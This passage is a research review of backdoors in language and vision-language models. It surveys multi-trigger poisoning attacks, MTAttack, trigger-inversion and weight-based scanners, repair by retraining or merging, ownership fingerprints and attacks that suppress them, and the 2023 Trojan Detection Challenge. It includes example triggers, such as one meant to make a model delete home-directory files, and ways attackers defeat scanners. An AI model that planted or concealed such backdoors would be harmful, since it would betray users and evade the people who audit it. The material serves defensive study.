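In Li and colleagues' comparison on CIFAR-10, Coward caught 99% of malicious updates and wrongly flagged 4% to 10% of honest ones. BackdoorIndicator caught 93% to 98% and wrongly flagged 23% to 31%. Part of the difference may come from using handwritten characters as the planted images for both methods, since Li and Dai had already found that these raised BackdoorIndicator's false alarm rate from 22% to 32%.

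BackdoorIndicator needs the planted images and the attacker's backdoor to share a label, while Coward needs their labels to differ. So an attacker who happened to choose the watermark's label would preserve the watermark and could pass Coward's test. The server would need to keep that label secret or change it from time to time.

### Removing unknown backdoors from language models

Two defences for language models use planted backdoors to remove others. A language model that writes free text has no fixed list of labels, so it matters instead whether the backdoors produce the same kind of output.

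Iwahana, Matsubayashi and colleagues (2026), in *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense*, assume that the defender knows what the attacker wants but not the trigger. In their main tests, the attacker's trigger makes the model comply with harmful requests it would normally refuse. The defender plants a second backdoor with the same effect, triggered by the word "BadMagic", then trains the model to refuse harmful requests containing that word. If both backdoors work through the same internal changes, removing the second should weaken the first.

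Their measurements support that idea. They recorded how each trigger shifted the model's internal activations and scored how similar the directions of the shifts were, with 1 meaning identical. In the middle and later layers, triggers of the same type scored between 0.8 and 1.0, and triggers of different types, such as an inserted word and a writing style, still scored between 0.6 and 0.8.

The method also works on several backdoors at once. Iwahana and colleagues planted three unknown triggers in the same model: a random string, a Shakespearean style and a sentence structure. In an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, these worked on 83%, 96% and 66% of harmful requests. After the defender removed the "BadMagic" backdoor, they worked on 0%, 3% and 0%, and none exceeded 4.1% in two other models. Ordinary fine-tuning on refusals was much less effective in the same Llama model, where single backdoors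 still worked on 24% to 88% of harmful requests.

Before the repair, the models with three unknown backdoors and the planted one also complied with 14% to 42% of harmful requests that contained no trigger. Most models with only one unknown backdoor and the planted one complied less often. Extra backdoors with the same effect can therefore be easier to notice, because the model also misbehaves without a trigger.

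The defence largely failed when the planted backdoor and the unknown one produced different outputs. Iwahana and colleagues planted a backdoor that made the model begin its answers with an insult, then removed it to see whether this would also weaken an unknown backdoor for harmful requests. The unknown backdoor's success rate fell from 80% to 62% in one model and from 83% to 48% in another, and it rose slightly in the third.

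Lin, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Backdoor Collapse*, try to avoid this problem by giving the known triggers the same output. Their method, Locphylax, plants two triggers that both produce a neutral phrase, and adds a term to the training objective that pulls the triggers' internal representations together. Inputs with the attacker's trigger then tend to end up in the same region of the model's final layer, and the model answers them with the defender's phrase instead of the attacker's output. Finally, the defender trains the model to answer inputs with the known triggers correctly, which also corrects its answers to inputs with the attacker's trigger.

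In one example, the attacker's trigger was "Current year: 2024", which made the model start its answer with "Aha". The defender's triggers were "Make life better" and "Ahihihihihi". The defender did not need to guess the attacker's output, because the defender's own planted output replaced it.

On a task that sorts film reviews into positive and negative, the method reduced the average attack success rate across three models from about 97% to 4.4%, with almost no loss of clean accuracy. The abstract reports an advantage of 28 to 69 percentage points over earlier methods. That range excludes Fine-Mixing, the strongest of them, which averaged 18.5%, only 14 points behind.

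Each result in that comparison concerns one unknown trigger. If an attacker planted several with different outputs, the defender's phrase would have to replace all of them. Iwahana and colleagues' method would need a planted backdoor for each kind of output. They suggest planting several and removing them together, but warn that this would take more computation and could make the model less useful. A defender can cover every label of a classifier this way, but cannot list every possible output of a language model.

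## Several triggers in one language model

A language model builds its output from tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10^47 different outputs of ten tokens, and the attacker can choose any of them as a target. *Mitigating Backdoors in Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) lists eight examples of triggers and their targets. In one, the word "widdershins" triggers a claim that the moon is made of green cheese. In another, "flummoxed" triggers an instruction to delete every file in the home directory. The target can also be a kind of behaviour, such as answering in French, which covers many different texts.

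The assumption that most labels are clean has no direct meaning without a list of labels. If every possible output counted as a label, an attacker who planted a thousand target sentences would infect a negligible share of the labels. But the defender would still have to find the infected ones. Nobody can run a separate trigger search for each of 10^47 outputs, and a random sample would almost certainly contain no targets.

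Trigger inversion is also harder for text, because a search can't change a word gradually as it can a pixel. *Inverting Trojans in LLMs* (2025) describes a method that assumes the defender has clean prompts for every suspected target response, so the defender needs a list of those responses before starting.

*LoRAScan* (2026) distinguishes two meanings of "multi-trigger" in this literature. A model can have several independent triggers, each of which activates a backdoor alone, or a composite trigger, whose parts must all be present. A composite trigger counts as one backdoor regardless of how many parts it has.

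### Three triggers for one label

Sivapiromrat, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Trigger Poisoning Amplifies Backdoor Vulnerabilities in LLMs*, tested independent triggers on tasks that have labels, such as classifying film reviews as positive or negative. They fine-tuned three open models with two to three billion parameters on ten tasks, each with about 500 examples. In five of the tasks, they inserted a trigger phrase ("James Bond", "Martin King" or "Paris France") into some texts and changed the labels of those texts to the attacker's choice.

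Each trigger appeared in 150 examples, or 3% of the training set, so a model with all three had a poisoning rate of 9%. Sivapiromrat and colleagues added the triggers to negative texts from tasks the models had not seen in training, and measured how often the models gave the attacker's label. As a control, they used "Tom Jerry", which was not a trigger. The table compares models trained with one trigger to models trained with all three.

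| Phrase | Llama 3.2-3B, one / three | Gemma 2-2B, one / three | Qwen 2.5-3B, one / three |
|---|---|---|---|
| James Bond | 89.5% / 88.2% | 98.6% / 98.8% | 89.1% / 89.1% |
| Martin King | 90.1% / 90.2% | 95.9% / 96.5% | 90.9% / 92.3% |
| Paris France | 91.7% / 91.5% | 94.4% / 94.9% | 91.2% / 90.7% |
| Tom Jerry (control) | 19.9% / 21.0% | 20.1% / 21.7% | 18.8% / 18.4% |

No trigger's success rate changed by more than 1.5 percentage points when the others were present. In the control, the models still misclassified about a fifth of these texts, so the triggers account for roughly 70 to 80 points of the success rates.

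Sivapiromrat and colleagues conclude that the triggers don't interfere with one another, but their experiment supports this only for triggers that share a target label. If a model confused "Martin King" with "James Bond", it would still give the attacker's answer, and the test would count that as a success. Similarly, in the ten-trigger image experiments, the confusion between the two checkerboards appeared only when their labels differed.

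### Phrases that nobody planted

Sivapiromrat and colleagues also tested altered versions of "James Bond". In a model trained with only that trigger, either word by itself was much less effective than the full phrase. Reversing the words lowered the success rate sharply, while variants such as "Jim Bond" kept some of the effect.

The researchers then trained models with additional triggers and varied how similar these were to "James Bond". They measured similarity using the tokens' embeddings, the lists of numbers a model uses to represent them. The most similar group included "Jim Bar" and "John Land". The table gives success rates for Llama.

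| Test phrase | James Bond only | With close triggers | With less close triggers | With distant triggers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| James Bond | 86.8% | 88.2% | 88.5% | 88.2% |
| James | 42.7% | 70.9% | 52.1% | 43.0% |
| Bond | 40.8% | 51.8% | 46.4% | 44.8% |
| One word inserted between the two | 74.3% | 89.1% | 82.2% | 70.3% |
| Two words inserted | 50.0% | 89.8% | 75.2% | 51.1% |
| Twenty words inserted | 43.7% | 86.4% | 65.3% | 45.7% |

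With close triggers, the backdoor still worked when twenty words separated "James" from "Bond", although the two words never appeared apart in training. The distant triggers also added poisoned examples but had almost no such effect, so the similarity of the triggers must matter more than the extra data.

A language model with a few similar triggers responds to many phrases that the attacker never planted, which makes its backdoors hard to count. Cross-activation between image triggers causes the same problem. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports that alternative trigger words also produced harmful responses in backdoored language models.

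### Retraining part of the model

To repair the Llama model with close triggers, Sivapiromrat and colleagues compared its weights with those of a clean model. The largest differences were in the token embeddings and the early MLP layers, which process each token's representation separately. The researchers reset selected parts of the model to their values before fine-tuning, then retrained those parts for ten epochs on the same dataset without the poison.

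| Parts retrained | Share of parameters | Average attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 90.3% |
| Embeddings | 12% | 86.6% |
| MLP layers 7–27 | 49% | 49.3% |
| MLP layers 0–20 | 49% | 34.5% |
| All MLP layers | 66% | 26.8% |
| Embeddings and all MLP layers | 78% | 23.0% |
| Whole model | 100% | 22.6% |

Retraining the embeddings and all the MLP layers brought the success rate close to the roughly 20% that the control phrase produced. The repair works on all the triggers at once, and the defender doesn't need to know any of them but does need a clean version of the training set. A defender who has one could retrain the whole model instead and get a similar result, and the selective method saves only 22% of the parameter updates.

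### When each trigger has its own output

Confusion between triggers becomes visible when each trigger is meant to produce a different output. In *MTAttack*, Wang, Pang and colleagues (2025) studied this in vision-language models, which take an image and a text prompt and reply in text. The attacker wants each of several image triggers to make the model mention a different concept in its caption, and can add poisoned examples to the fine-tuning data but does not control the training.

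They first adapted older image triggers by giving each target its own trigger and combining the poisoned data. On the model LLaVA-1.5 and the photo collection Flickr30K, one of these triggers, a wave pattern called SIG, had a success rate of 93.0% with one target, 51.1% with two and 27.9% with four. With four targets, another 69.4% of triggered images produced one of the attacker's other targets. The model therefore responded to the trigger in 97% of the images, but produced the right target about as often as chance.

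This happened because the image encoder, which turns a picture into numbers, gave similar numbers to images with different triggers, so the rest of the model had little to distinguish them by. *MTAttack* avoids this by using a copy of the encoder, which is often public, to design all the triggers together. It optimises them so that images with the same trigger get similar numbers, while images with different triggers get numbers that differ from one another's and from those of clean images. Fine-tuning then links each group of images to its own text, and the images don't have to resemble the target concept.

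| Model and dataset | One target | Two targets | Four targets | Wrong target, with four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniGPT-v2, Flickr30K | 98.1% | 98.0% | 99.0% | 0.2% |
| MiniGPT-v2, COCO | 99.8% | 99.4% | 99.2% | 0.03% |
| LLaVA-1.5, Flickr30K | 99.9% | 98.5% | 98.1% | 1.9% |
| LLaVA-1.5, COCO | 100% | 99.4% | 99.4% | 0.6% |
| Qwen2.5-VL, Flickr30K | 93.6% | 98.5% | 95.6% | 4.3% |
| Qwen2.5-VL, COCO | 99.5% | 98.1% | 98.5% | 0.9% |

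In every row, the success rate with four targets is within two points of the rate with one. Some older triggers also worked well with four targets on some models. Blended, a faint overlay, reached 92.4% on LLaVA-1.5 and Flickr30K, but only 45.5% on Qwen2.5-VL. Interference therefore depends on the triggers and the model as well as on the number of targets. Wang and colleagues tested at most four targets, so their results don't show where any limit might be.

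They also tried some defences. On LLaVA-1.5, the four-target attack still had a 96.8% success rate after they discarded the 20% of training samples that a detector ranked most suspicious. On Qwen2.5-VL, the backdoor still worked more than 80% of the time after further fine-tuning on twice as much clean data as the poisoning had used. They did not test a method that inspects the finished model for targets.

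### Eight behaviours in one text model

In *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization*, Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues (2026) planted up to eight backdoors in the same language model, each with a different effect. The backdoors switch the output to French or German, make its tone positive or negative, force it into upper or lower case, or produce the fixed sentence "MY NAME IS BOB" or "MY NAME IS ALICE". Each trigger is a sequence of three rare words, and each backdoor accounted for 1% of the training examples. The experiments covered six models with one to eight billion parameters. Two of the models already had French and German backdoors from their original training.

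The researchers then removed one backdoor at a time by training the model to ignore its trigger, and measured how well the other seven still worked. In the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, removing the German backdoor or either of the case backdoors also disabled the French one. By contrast, the two fixed-sentence backdoors almost always survived the removal of other kinds of backdoor, with success rates near 100%. Training on clean text alone did not weaken any of the backdoors.

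To explain the pattern, Bouger and colleagues measured how much each removal changed the activity of every attention head and MLP layer on text containing a given trigger. Removing one backdoor disabled another only when it changed the model in nearly the same way as removing the other directly. In the four Llama and Qwen models, the rank correlation between the distance separating these two sets of changes and the other backdoor's remaining success rate averaged between 0.88 and 0.95.

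These transfers between different behaviours are surprising, because Iwahana and colleagues found that removing a backdoor for insults did little to a backdoor for harmful requests. The form of the triggers may explain part of the difference, since Bouger and colleagues acknowledge that a model trained to ignore one sequence of three rare words may learn to ignore all such sequences. Even under these favourable conditions, removing one backdoor did not reliably remove the rest.

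### Searching for the attacker's output

BAIT, a scanner from 2025, keeps the search for targets manageable by looking only for their first token. As *Detecting Data Poisoning in Code Generation LLMs via Black-Box, Vulnerability-Oriented Scanning* (2026) explains, a backdoored model given an ordinary prompt followed by the first token of the attacker's target text tends to complete that text even without the trigger. BAIT therefore tries every token in the vocabulary in that position. After most tokens, the continuation varies from prompt to prompt, but if it stays the same, BAIT treats it as a planted target.

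This replaces 10^47 possible outputs with about 50,000 starting points. According to *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* (2026), BAIT reached an average AUROC of 0.98 on 153 models, compared with about 0.61 for the other methods tested.

BAIT doesn't need most outputs to be clean. In the tests described in the *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), it flagged a model if its score exceeded a fixed threshold of 0.9. A second target with a different beginning would therefore give BAIT another chance to find a target. Those tests covered ordinary and composite triggers, and a composite trigger has only one target.

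Targets that begin with the same words might lower BAIT's score. Given "MY", a model with both of the fixed-sentence backdoors above might continue "NAME IS" every time and then split its probability between "BOB" and "ALICE". If both names were equally likely, neither could be highly probable. This is a prediction from BAIT's design, not a measured failure. The other six backdoors in that model pose a more basic problem because they have no fixed text to find; a French continuation, for example, differs with every prompt.

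BAIT also says nothing about how many triggers lead to a target, since it never looks for them.

### Searching for the trigger

Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, use the fact that language models tend to memorise the examples that poisoned them. Their scanner prompts the model to reproduce such examples, then looks for recurring strings and ranks them by how strongly they affect the model's outputs and attention patterns. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) notes that the method needs no prior knowledge of the trigger or the target, but mainly suits triggers with fixed wording.

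A ranked list can include several triggers from one model, and the method doesn't compare a trigger's strength with that of clean labels. It detected 36 of 41 backdoored models, and AI News reports no false alarms on 13 clean ones. These main results are counts of models, so they don't show how many triggers the method would recover from a model with several.

The scanner's success also depends on how readily the model leaks its poisoned data. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a model whose backdoor responded to obsessive talk about Harry Potter. Only one of the 512 texts the model generated without a prompt was related to the backdoor. The scanner could easily miss a trigger that leaks this rarely if the model has memorised another trigger more strongly.

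Qin, Hua and colleagues instead started with a known backdoor behaviour and tried to work out which situations trigger it. They succeeded on toy examples but failed in more realistic settings. A defender using this approach would have to repeat the search for every behaviour an attacker might have planted, and could miss any that nobody thought of.

### Reading triggers from the weights

The method in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* doesn't run the suspect model. It compares the model's weights with those of a trusted reference and calculates, for each token, how strongly the change in weights acts on that token's representation. Some tokens score highly after any fine-tuning, so the method standardises the score σ of token k against a small set of clean fine-tuned models:

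z(k) = (σ(k) − μ(k)) / s(k)

Here μ and s are the average and standard deviation of that token's score across the clean models. The method calculates z at several places in the early layers, keeps each token's highest value and returns the token with the highest value overall. In all 14 ordinary backdoored models, it returned part of the trigger phrase.

Because μ and s come from other models, extra triggers can't distort them the way infected labels distort the baseline in *Neural Cleanse*. But the method returns only one token, so it would identify at most one trigger in a model with several. Every test model had only one. An edit based on the recovered token removed the backdoor, so a defender could try removing one trigger and scanning again.

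An attacker who knew the formula could defeat the method by penalising high scores for the trigger during training. This reduced exact recovery from two out of two models to none at every penalty strength, and the backdoor still worked every time. But in all eight penalised models, the trigger ranked first in at least one of the places examined, so the study suggests reporting one candidate from each place, ten in all. A longer list could also include additional triggers, but its effect on false alarms is unknown.

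*Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* (Tanveer, 2026) describes a scanner called Neural Sentinel, which can compare a model's weights with a clean reference but doesn't require one. The scanner inserts rare and special tokens into prompts and checks whether the model responds with something that looks like an action, such as a request to run a program. One such response is enough for the scanner to classify the model as "backdoored", however the model responds to other tokens.

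Neural Sentinel keeps searching after it finds one working token. In one altered Llama model, it found six tokens that each produced a request to open the calculator. Tanveer counts them as evidence about one model, not as six separate backdoors.

The scanner is less useful for clearing a model. It labelled four of five backdoored models "backdoored" and the fifth, along with all 17 clean models, "suspicious", so no model received the verdict "clean". Tanveer had refined the rules using these models, so the results don't estimate accuracy on new ones.

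The table sets out how the four scanners would deal with more than one trigger.

| Scanner | Standard for a positive result | What it returns | Tests relevant to number |
|---|---|---|---|
| BAIT | Fixed threshold of 0.9 | A suspected target text, no trigger | Ordinary and composite triggers |
| Bullwinkel and colleagues | Characteristic outputs and attention patterns | Ranked candidate triggers | Results counted by model |
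| *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* | Clean fine-tuned versions of the same base model | One token | One trigger per model |
| Neural Sentinel | Fixed rules about suspicious actions | Every working token it finds | Six working tokens in one model |

None of these standards requires most of a model's outputs to be clean, so the number of triggers matters mainly to a defender who wants to repair the model.

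### Repair without a search

Chen, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Lethe*, avoid searching for triggers altogether. The defender fine-tunes a trusted copy of the original model on a small amount of clean data, 10% of the training set by default, and merges it with the suspect model. In the simplest version, each merged weight is

θ = t·θ_clean + (1 − t)·θ_suspect

where t sets the clean model's share. By default, *Lethe* uses a variant that follows an arc between the two sets of weights instead of a straight line. It also adds dictionary definitions of important words to each prompt, to draw the model's attention away from a possible trigger.

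Chen and colleagues report strong results against "multi-trigger" attacks, but they use the term for composite triggers. On film reviews, their defense reduced the success rate of one such attack from 100% to between 3.3% and 6.6% in three models. Most of the reduction came from merging. On a task that sorts messages by emotion, merging alone reduced the attack's success rate in Llama-2 from 100% to 12.9%, the dictionary definitions alone reduced it to 98.2%, and the two together reduced it to 3.1%.

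The comparison tested each attack separately, so the results don't show what happens when one model contains several independent backdoors. Merging changes the whole model and doesn't require knowing how many backdoors there are, so it could weaken many of them together. But it might not weaken them all equally, since the success rates remaining after merging ranged from zero to 16% even among the separate attacks.

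## Thousands of owner-planted fingerprints in one language model

Bouger and colleagues planted eight backdoors in one language model. Researchers who want to protect models from theft have stored thousands of similar secret associations in a single model, which gives some idea of how many a language model can hold.

A model fingerprint is a secret prompt, called the key, paired with a response that the owner trains the model to give. For example, a company might publish a model under a licence that forbids commercial use, and later suspect that a paid service is running it. The company can then send its keys to the service. If the service returns enough of the trained responses, the company has evidence that the service uses its model, without seeing the weights.

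### How a fingerprint differs from a backdoor

Owners plant fingerprints much as attackers plant backdoors, by fine-tuning the model on examples that pair a secret input with a fixed output. *Scalable Fingerprinting of Large Language Models* (Nasery, Hayase and colleagues, 2025) traces the idea to 2018, when researchers first used backdoor techniques to prove ownership of a model.

The outputs are harmless, but a more important difference for counting is that a fingerprint has to work on only one exact prompt, which the model can memorise along with its response. A trigger such as "James Bond" has to work inside texts the attacker has never seen, so the model must learn a rule that overrides the rest of the text.

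In *MERGEPRINT*, Yamabe, Waseda and colleagues (2024) measured how closely a prompt must match a 174-character key to trigger the secret response. When they replaced 1% of the characters at random, the model still gave the response 91% of the time. The rate fell to 46% when they replaced 5%, and to zero when they replaced 20%.

### Why owners want so many

An owner may be able to use each fingerprint only once, because a dishonest service that learns the key can block it. Owners may also want to put different fingerprints in each customer's copy to trace leaks. Customers could then compare their copies and refuse to answer any prompt on which the copies disagree.

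Nasery and colleagues counter this by putting each fingerprint in a random subset of the copies, so that all the colluding customers' copies share some fingerprints. In a simulation with 2,048 copies and three colluding customers, the owner needed about 500 fingerprints in each copy to identify one of the three almost every time.

Earlier schemes embedded at most 100 fingerprints. One obstacle was the choice of key. A model can memorise a string of random words with little effect on its ordinary behaviour, but a service can easily recognise and block such prompts. Ordinary English sentences are harder to block, but when Nasery and colleagues paired them with randomly chosen responses, the model's performance dropped significantly beyond 256 fingerprints.

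### Choosing plausible but unlikely responses

Their solution was to keep the English keys and change how they chose the responses:

1. A public language model writes the beginning of an ordinary sentence, which becomes the key.
2. The model that will carry the fingerprint ranks every possible next token by probability.
3. The owner sets aside the most likely tokens, stopping when their probabilities add up to at least 80%.
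4. The owner picks one of the next three tokens at random as the secret response.

Suppose the most likely tokens have probabilities of 50%, 20%, 12%, 6%, 4% and 2%. The first three add up to 82%, so the response is one of the other three. The group set aside in step 3 is called the nucleus, and Nasery and colleagues call their method Perinucleus sampling because it picks from just outside the nucleus.

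One key is "Proteins are the building blocks of life, and they play a vital role". The secret response begins with "as", where most writers would continue with "in". The method can produce longer responses by letting the model continue normally after the first token, but the main experiments used one-token responses.

Such a response takes little training because the model gave it an average probability of 1.4% before training. A token picked at random from the model's vocabulary of about 128,000 has an average probability of 0.0008%. Making such a token the most likely one after an ordinary sentence requires much larger changes to the weights, which also affect the model's responses to similar sentences.

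Yamabe and colleagues' results also suggest that plausible responses are more likely to survive model merging. They planted different kinds of response and then merged the fingerprinted model with another. Single words survived every time, 20-digit numbers survived 53% of the time, and random strings never did. They attribute the differences to how likely the model was to produce each response in the first place.

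The drawback of plausible responses is that an unrelated model might give them by chance. Because the owner picks secretly among three tokens, the chance of a match is at most one in three for each key. If the owner tests M fingerprints and requires m matches, the probability of a false accusation is at most

exp(−(2/M)·(m − M/3)²)

provided m is greater than M/3. With 1,024 fingerprints, 401 matches keep this probability below 0.1%. Ten matches out of ten would also be enough, so owners need thousands of fingerprints mainly to replace used ones and to tell copies apart.

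### Keeping the model close to the original

Nasery and colleagues also regularised the training to limit how far it could change the model. After each training step, they replaced the weights with a mixture of 25% new weights and 75% original ones. They also used ordinary text generated by the original model for a quarter of the training data, so that the model kept training on its normal behaviour while it learned the fingerprints.

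The table shows how each measure affected Llama-3.1-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model, with 1,024 planted fingerprints that used English keys. The benchmark, OpenLLM, averages scores on six tests of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics. The last column gives the share of fingerprints that still worked after further fine-tuning on Alpaca, a standard set of instructions and answers.

| Responses | Regularised training | Benchmark score | Fingerprints surviving fine-tuning |
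|---|---|---|---|
| Random | No | 43.5 | 39.8% |
| Random | Yes | 55.8 | 8.9% |
| Perinucleus | No | 58.0 | 97.1% |
| Perinucleus | Yes | 61.1 | 77% |

Better responses raised the score by 14.5 points without regularisation and by 5.3 points with it. Regularisation protected performance but made the fingerprints easier to erase, because the model learned them less firmly.

With both measures, Nasery and colleagues planted up to 24,576 fingerprints in the same model without significantly lowering its benchmark score. That is about a hundred times the 256 fingerprints at which random responses became a problem.

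### How many survive changes to the model

Earlier studies of whether backdoors survive fine-tuning planted only a few. *Sleeper Agents* (2024), for example, planted two. Nasery and colleagues found that as they planted more fingerprints, a smaller share survived fine-tuning, but the number that survived kept rising. When they planted 8,192, over 60% (more than 4,900) still worked after fine-tuning.

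They also merged a model containing 1,024 fingerprints with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a version of the same model trained to follow instructions. When the two models had equal weight, 61% of the fingerprints survived. When the fingerprinted model's weight was 20%, 10.6% survived, which is still more than 100 working fingerprints. A repair that removes most of the planted associations can therefore leave many in place if the model started with a thousand.

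In a smaller test, Yamabe and colleagues planted 20 fingerprints in WizardMath-7B, a model specialised in mathematics, and merged it in equal parts with a chat model. Each secret response was a common word. Seventeen of the 20 responses appeared in at least 96% of attempts, but "Dog" appeared in only 17%, and "House" and "Lamp" never appeared. Yamabe and colleagues suggest that some words are harder to embed. The first fingerprint still worked with all the others present, unlike the early triggers in the sequential image experiments, most of which weakened as more were added.

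### Suppressing fingerprints without finding them

A dishonest service can stop fingerprints from working without discovering the keys. Nasery, Contente and colleagues (2025) attacked ten schemes, including the scalable one, in *Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?* They assumed the service has the model's weights and knows how the scheme works, but doesn't know which fingerprints the owner chose.

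Their attack works because a model is usually far more confident about a memorised response than about an ordinary one. When the model is unusually sure of its first token, the service blocks that token and similar ones for the first few steps of the answer, then lets the model continue normally. Blocking only the first choice was not enough against a lenient owner, because the model often gave the secret response a few words later.

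The attack suppressed every fingerprint planted with the scalable scheme, even when the owner accepted the fingerprint response anywhere in the model's answer. The model's usefulness, averaged over four benchmarks, fell by less than 5%. Owners can't easily prevent this suppression by training the fingerprints less firmly, because fine-tuning then erases more of them.

Nasery, Contente and colleagues tested models with 16 and 128 fingerprints, not thousands. But the attack treats each answer separately, so a larger number alone shouldn't protect the owner. A defender could try the same method against backdoors that produce fixed text. It would probably work less well against a backdoor that switches the language or tone, because many different first tokens would then achieve the attacker's goal.

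Services can also combine several models. Fu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Inhibitory Attacks on Backdoor-based Fingerprinting for Large Language Models*, ran three models together, each with different fingerprints. At every step, the system listed each model's 20 most likely tokens and generally kept only those on at least two lists. This suppressed all the fingerprints from three earlier schemes, and the combination performed at least as well as the best of the three models. Fu and colleagues did not test the scalable scheme, which might resist better because its responses are plausible enough to appear on other models' lists too.

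### Later tests of the scalable scheme

Two later studies found the scalable scheme much more fragile. Gloaguen, Staab and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Fingerprinting via Semantically Conditioned Watermarks*, planted 1,024 of its fingerprints in each of three models and fine-tuned each one in six ways. The ownership test succeeded in only one of the 18 cases. Sun, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of Ownership*, planted the same number, and the test failed after all four kinds of fine-tuning they tried. It also failed in 11 of 12 cases when they added a short instruction before each prompt, such as one telling the model to reason first.

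Differences between the tests may explain why these results seem to contradict the 77% survival rate. Gloaguen and colleagues used long responses and required an exact match, so one changed word counted as a failure. They also fine-tuned with a higher learning rate and required 401 matches, so a model that still gave 400 secret responses would have failed. An owner needs that many matches to prove a claim, but an attacker may need only one working backdoor.

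Training can also protect fingerprints against added instructions. In Nasery and colleagues' own tests, such instructions cut the share of working fingerprints from 99% to 55%. When they included them in the training, the share stayed above 98%, with either 1,024 or 4,096 fingerprints.

The fingerprints were hard to recognise from the text alone. When Gloaguen and colleagues asked GPT-5 mini to pick out suspicious prompts, it detected none of the scalable scheme's keys, though it did recognise those of an older scheme that used random strings.

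Planting fingerprints may also come to require less computation. *Prompt2Fingerprint* (2026) presents a generator that turns a written description of a fingerprint into weights that implant it, with no further training of the language model. An attacker could presumably build a similar generator for backdoors.

Both studies that found the scalable scheme fragile propose planting one broad fingerprint instead of many narrow ones. In Gloaguen and colleagues' method, any prompt in French makes the model slightly favour certain words, and the owner detects the pattern by combining 1,000 responses. Sun and colleagues train the model to phrase its conclusions in particular ways when it answers mathematical or medical questions. Each method passed every test of fine-tuning and added instructions in its own study.

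A broad rule of this kind is more like a backdoor because it works on prompts that the owner did not use in training. It may also be easier to notice. Nasery, Contente and colleagues studied a similar fingerprint meant only for health questions and found its word pattern in about 35% of texts the model generated from unrelated prompts.

### From fingerprints to harmful backdoors

The figure of 24,576 measures how many exact prompts a model can memorise, not how many backdoors would work inside arbitrary text. An attacker who hides a trigger in a web page or an email doesn't control the surrounding words, so a key that fails when a tenth of its characters change would be of little use there. The figure is more relevant to an attacker who can send the model a complete prompt.

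The scalable scheme also gives the owner almost no choice of response, because the model's probabilities narrow it to three tokens. An attacker who wants the model to delete files or recommend a particular product needs a specific output, which may be very unlikely after an ordinary sentence. For an attacker who wants natural-looking triggers, the limit of about 256 for random responses may be a better guide.

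But attackers don't always need natural-looking triggers. In the tests by Nasery and colleagues, random words worked at large scale as both key and response, with little effect on the model's performance. If nobody filters the prompts, an attacker could therefore store many arbitrary outputs, as long as each has its own exact key.

The experiments give much less evidence about whether a backdoor scanner would find thousands of fingerprints in one model, because they test only whether the fingerprints work, survive changes and look natural. Even if a scanner such as BAIT missed them, that would be little evidence that it would also miss harmful backdoors. Such a scanner looks for fixed text, which a plausible one-token response doesn't provide, while a thousand backdoors that each produce a different harmful sentence would give it a thousand texts to find.

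## Detection contests, and backdoors found in models in use

A 2023 contest, the Trojan Detection Challenge, came close to the case of a thousand harmful texts hidden in one model. ("Trojan" is the usual word for a backdoor in these contests.) The organisers trained language models to produce unwanted texts in response to secret prompts, then asked entrants to find the prompts. Organisers of such contests know exactly how many triggers they planted, but entrants have to find them without knowing the number.

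### A thousand triggers in one language model

NeurIPS's *TDC 2023 (LLM Edition)* (2023) mentions "thousands of trojans" in the model. *Trojan Detection in Large Language Models* (2024), by contest participants Maloyan, Verma and colleagues, gives the figure as 1,000 per model, as does a table of past contests in *Trojan horse hunt in deep forecasting models* (2026). The contest had models of two sizes, with 1.4 and 6.9 billion parameters. According to CodaLab's *Trojan Detection Challenge 2023* (2023), it used different models for the practice phase and the final test. That makes four models, which together would have held 4,000 triggers, and this may explain the organisers' wording.

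Each model had 1,000 triggers, ten for each of 100 target texts. Entrants received the model's weights, all 100 target texts and the triggers for 20 of them. They had to work out the triggers for the other 80.

The organisers scored each entry in two ways. Recall measured how closely the submitted triggers matched the planted ones. For each planted trigger y, the scoring program took the most similar submitted trigger x for the same target, and then averaged the results:

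recall = average over y of [ max over x of BLEU(x, y) ]

BLEU measures how many short runs of words two texts share, on a scale from 0 to 1. The contest's other score, REASR, measured how closely the model's output matched the target text when the prompt was an entrant's trigger. An entrant could score well on REASR with any prompt that elicited text close to the target, whether or not the organisers had planted that prompt.

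| Method | Recall | Forced-output score |
|---|---|---|
| PEZ | 0.105 | 0.052 |
| GBDA | 0.116 | 0.056 |
| UAT | 0.131 | 0.030 |
| ARCA | 0.077 | 0.358 |
| GCG, published version | 0.109 | 0.068 |
| GCG, winning team | 0.167 | 0.987 |

All of these methods use the model's gradients to search for a prompt. GCG, for example, starts with an arbitrary string and uses the gradient to list promising replacements for each token. It then tries a random selection of these replacements, keeps the one that makes the target text most likely, and repeats.

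The winning team could make the model produce almost any target text, but it found hardly any of the planted triggers. Maloyan and colleagues estimate that random sentences in the style of the known triggers would have a recall of 0.14 to 0.17, because they share some words with the planted triggers by chance. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) reports a random score of 0.14, which is 0.027 below the winner's. A team that recovered 24 of the 800 triggers exactly and guessed the rest would have scored about as well as the winner.

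### Why a working prompt need not be a planted one

A language model can be given about 10^47 different ten-token prompts. If only one in 10^40 of them made the model produce a particular target text, ten million prompts would work, and the organisers would have planted ten of them. A search that stops at the first working prompt would almost certainly find one they had not planted.

The search could still find the planted triggers if they worked better than anything similar to them. Maloyan and colleagues tested this on the practice models by starting from known triggers and changing them slightly. The changed versions often scored better than the originals, so the search could move past a planted trigger instead of stopping there. The organisers tried to correct this in the final models, where improving on a planted trigger took more steps but was still often possible. Maloyan and colleagues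 also tried several other objectives for the search, but none singled out the planted triggers.

One team found that a known trigger for one target was a good starting point when searching for a trigger for another, even when the two triggers and their targets had nothing in common. The backdoors must therefore have shared some structure inside the model. Starting from a known trigger helped the team find working prompts faster, but it didn't help them identify the planted ones.

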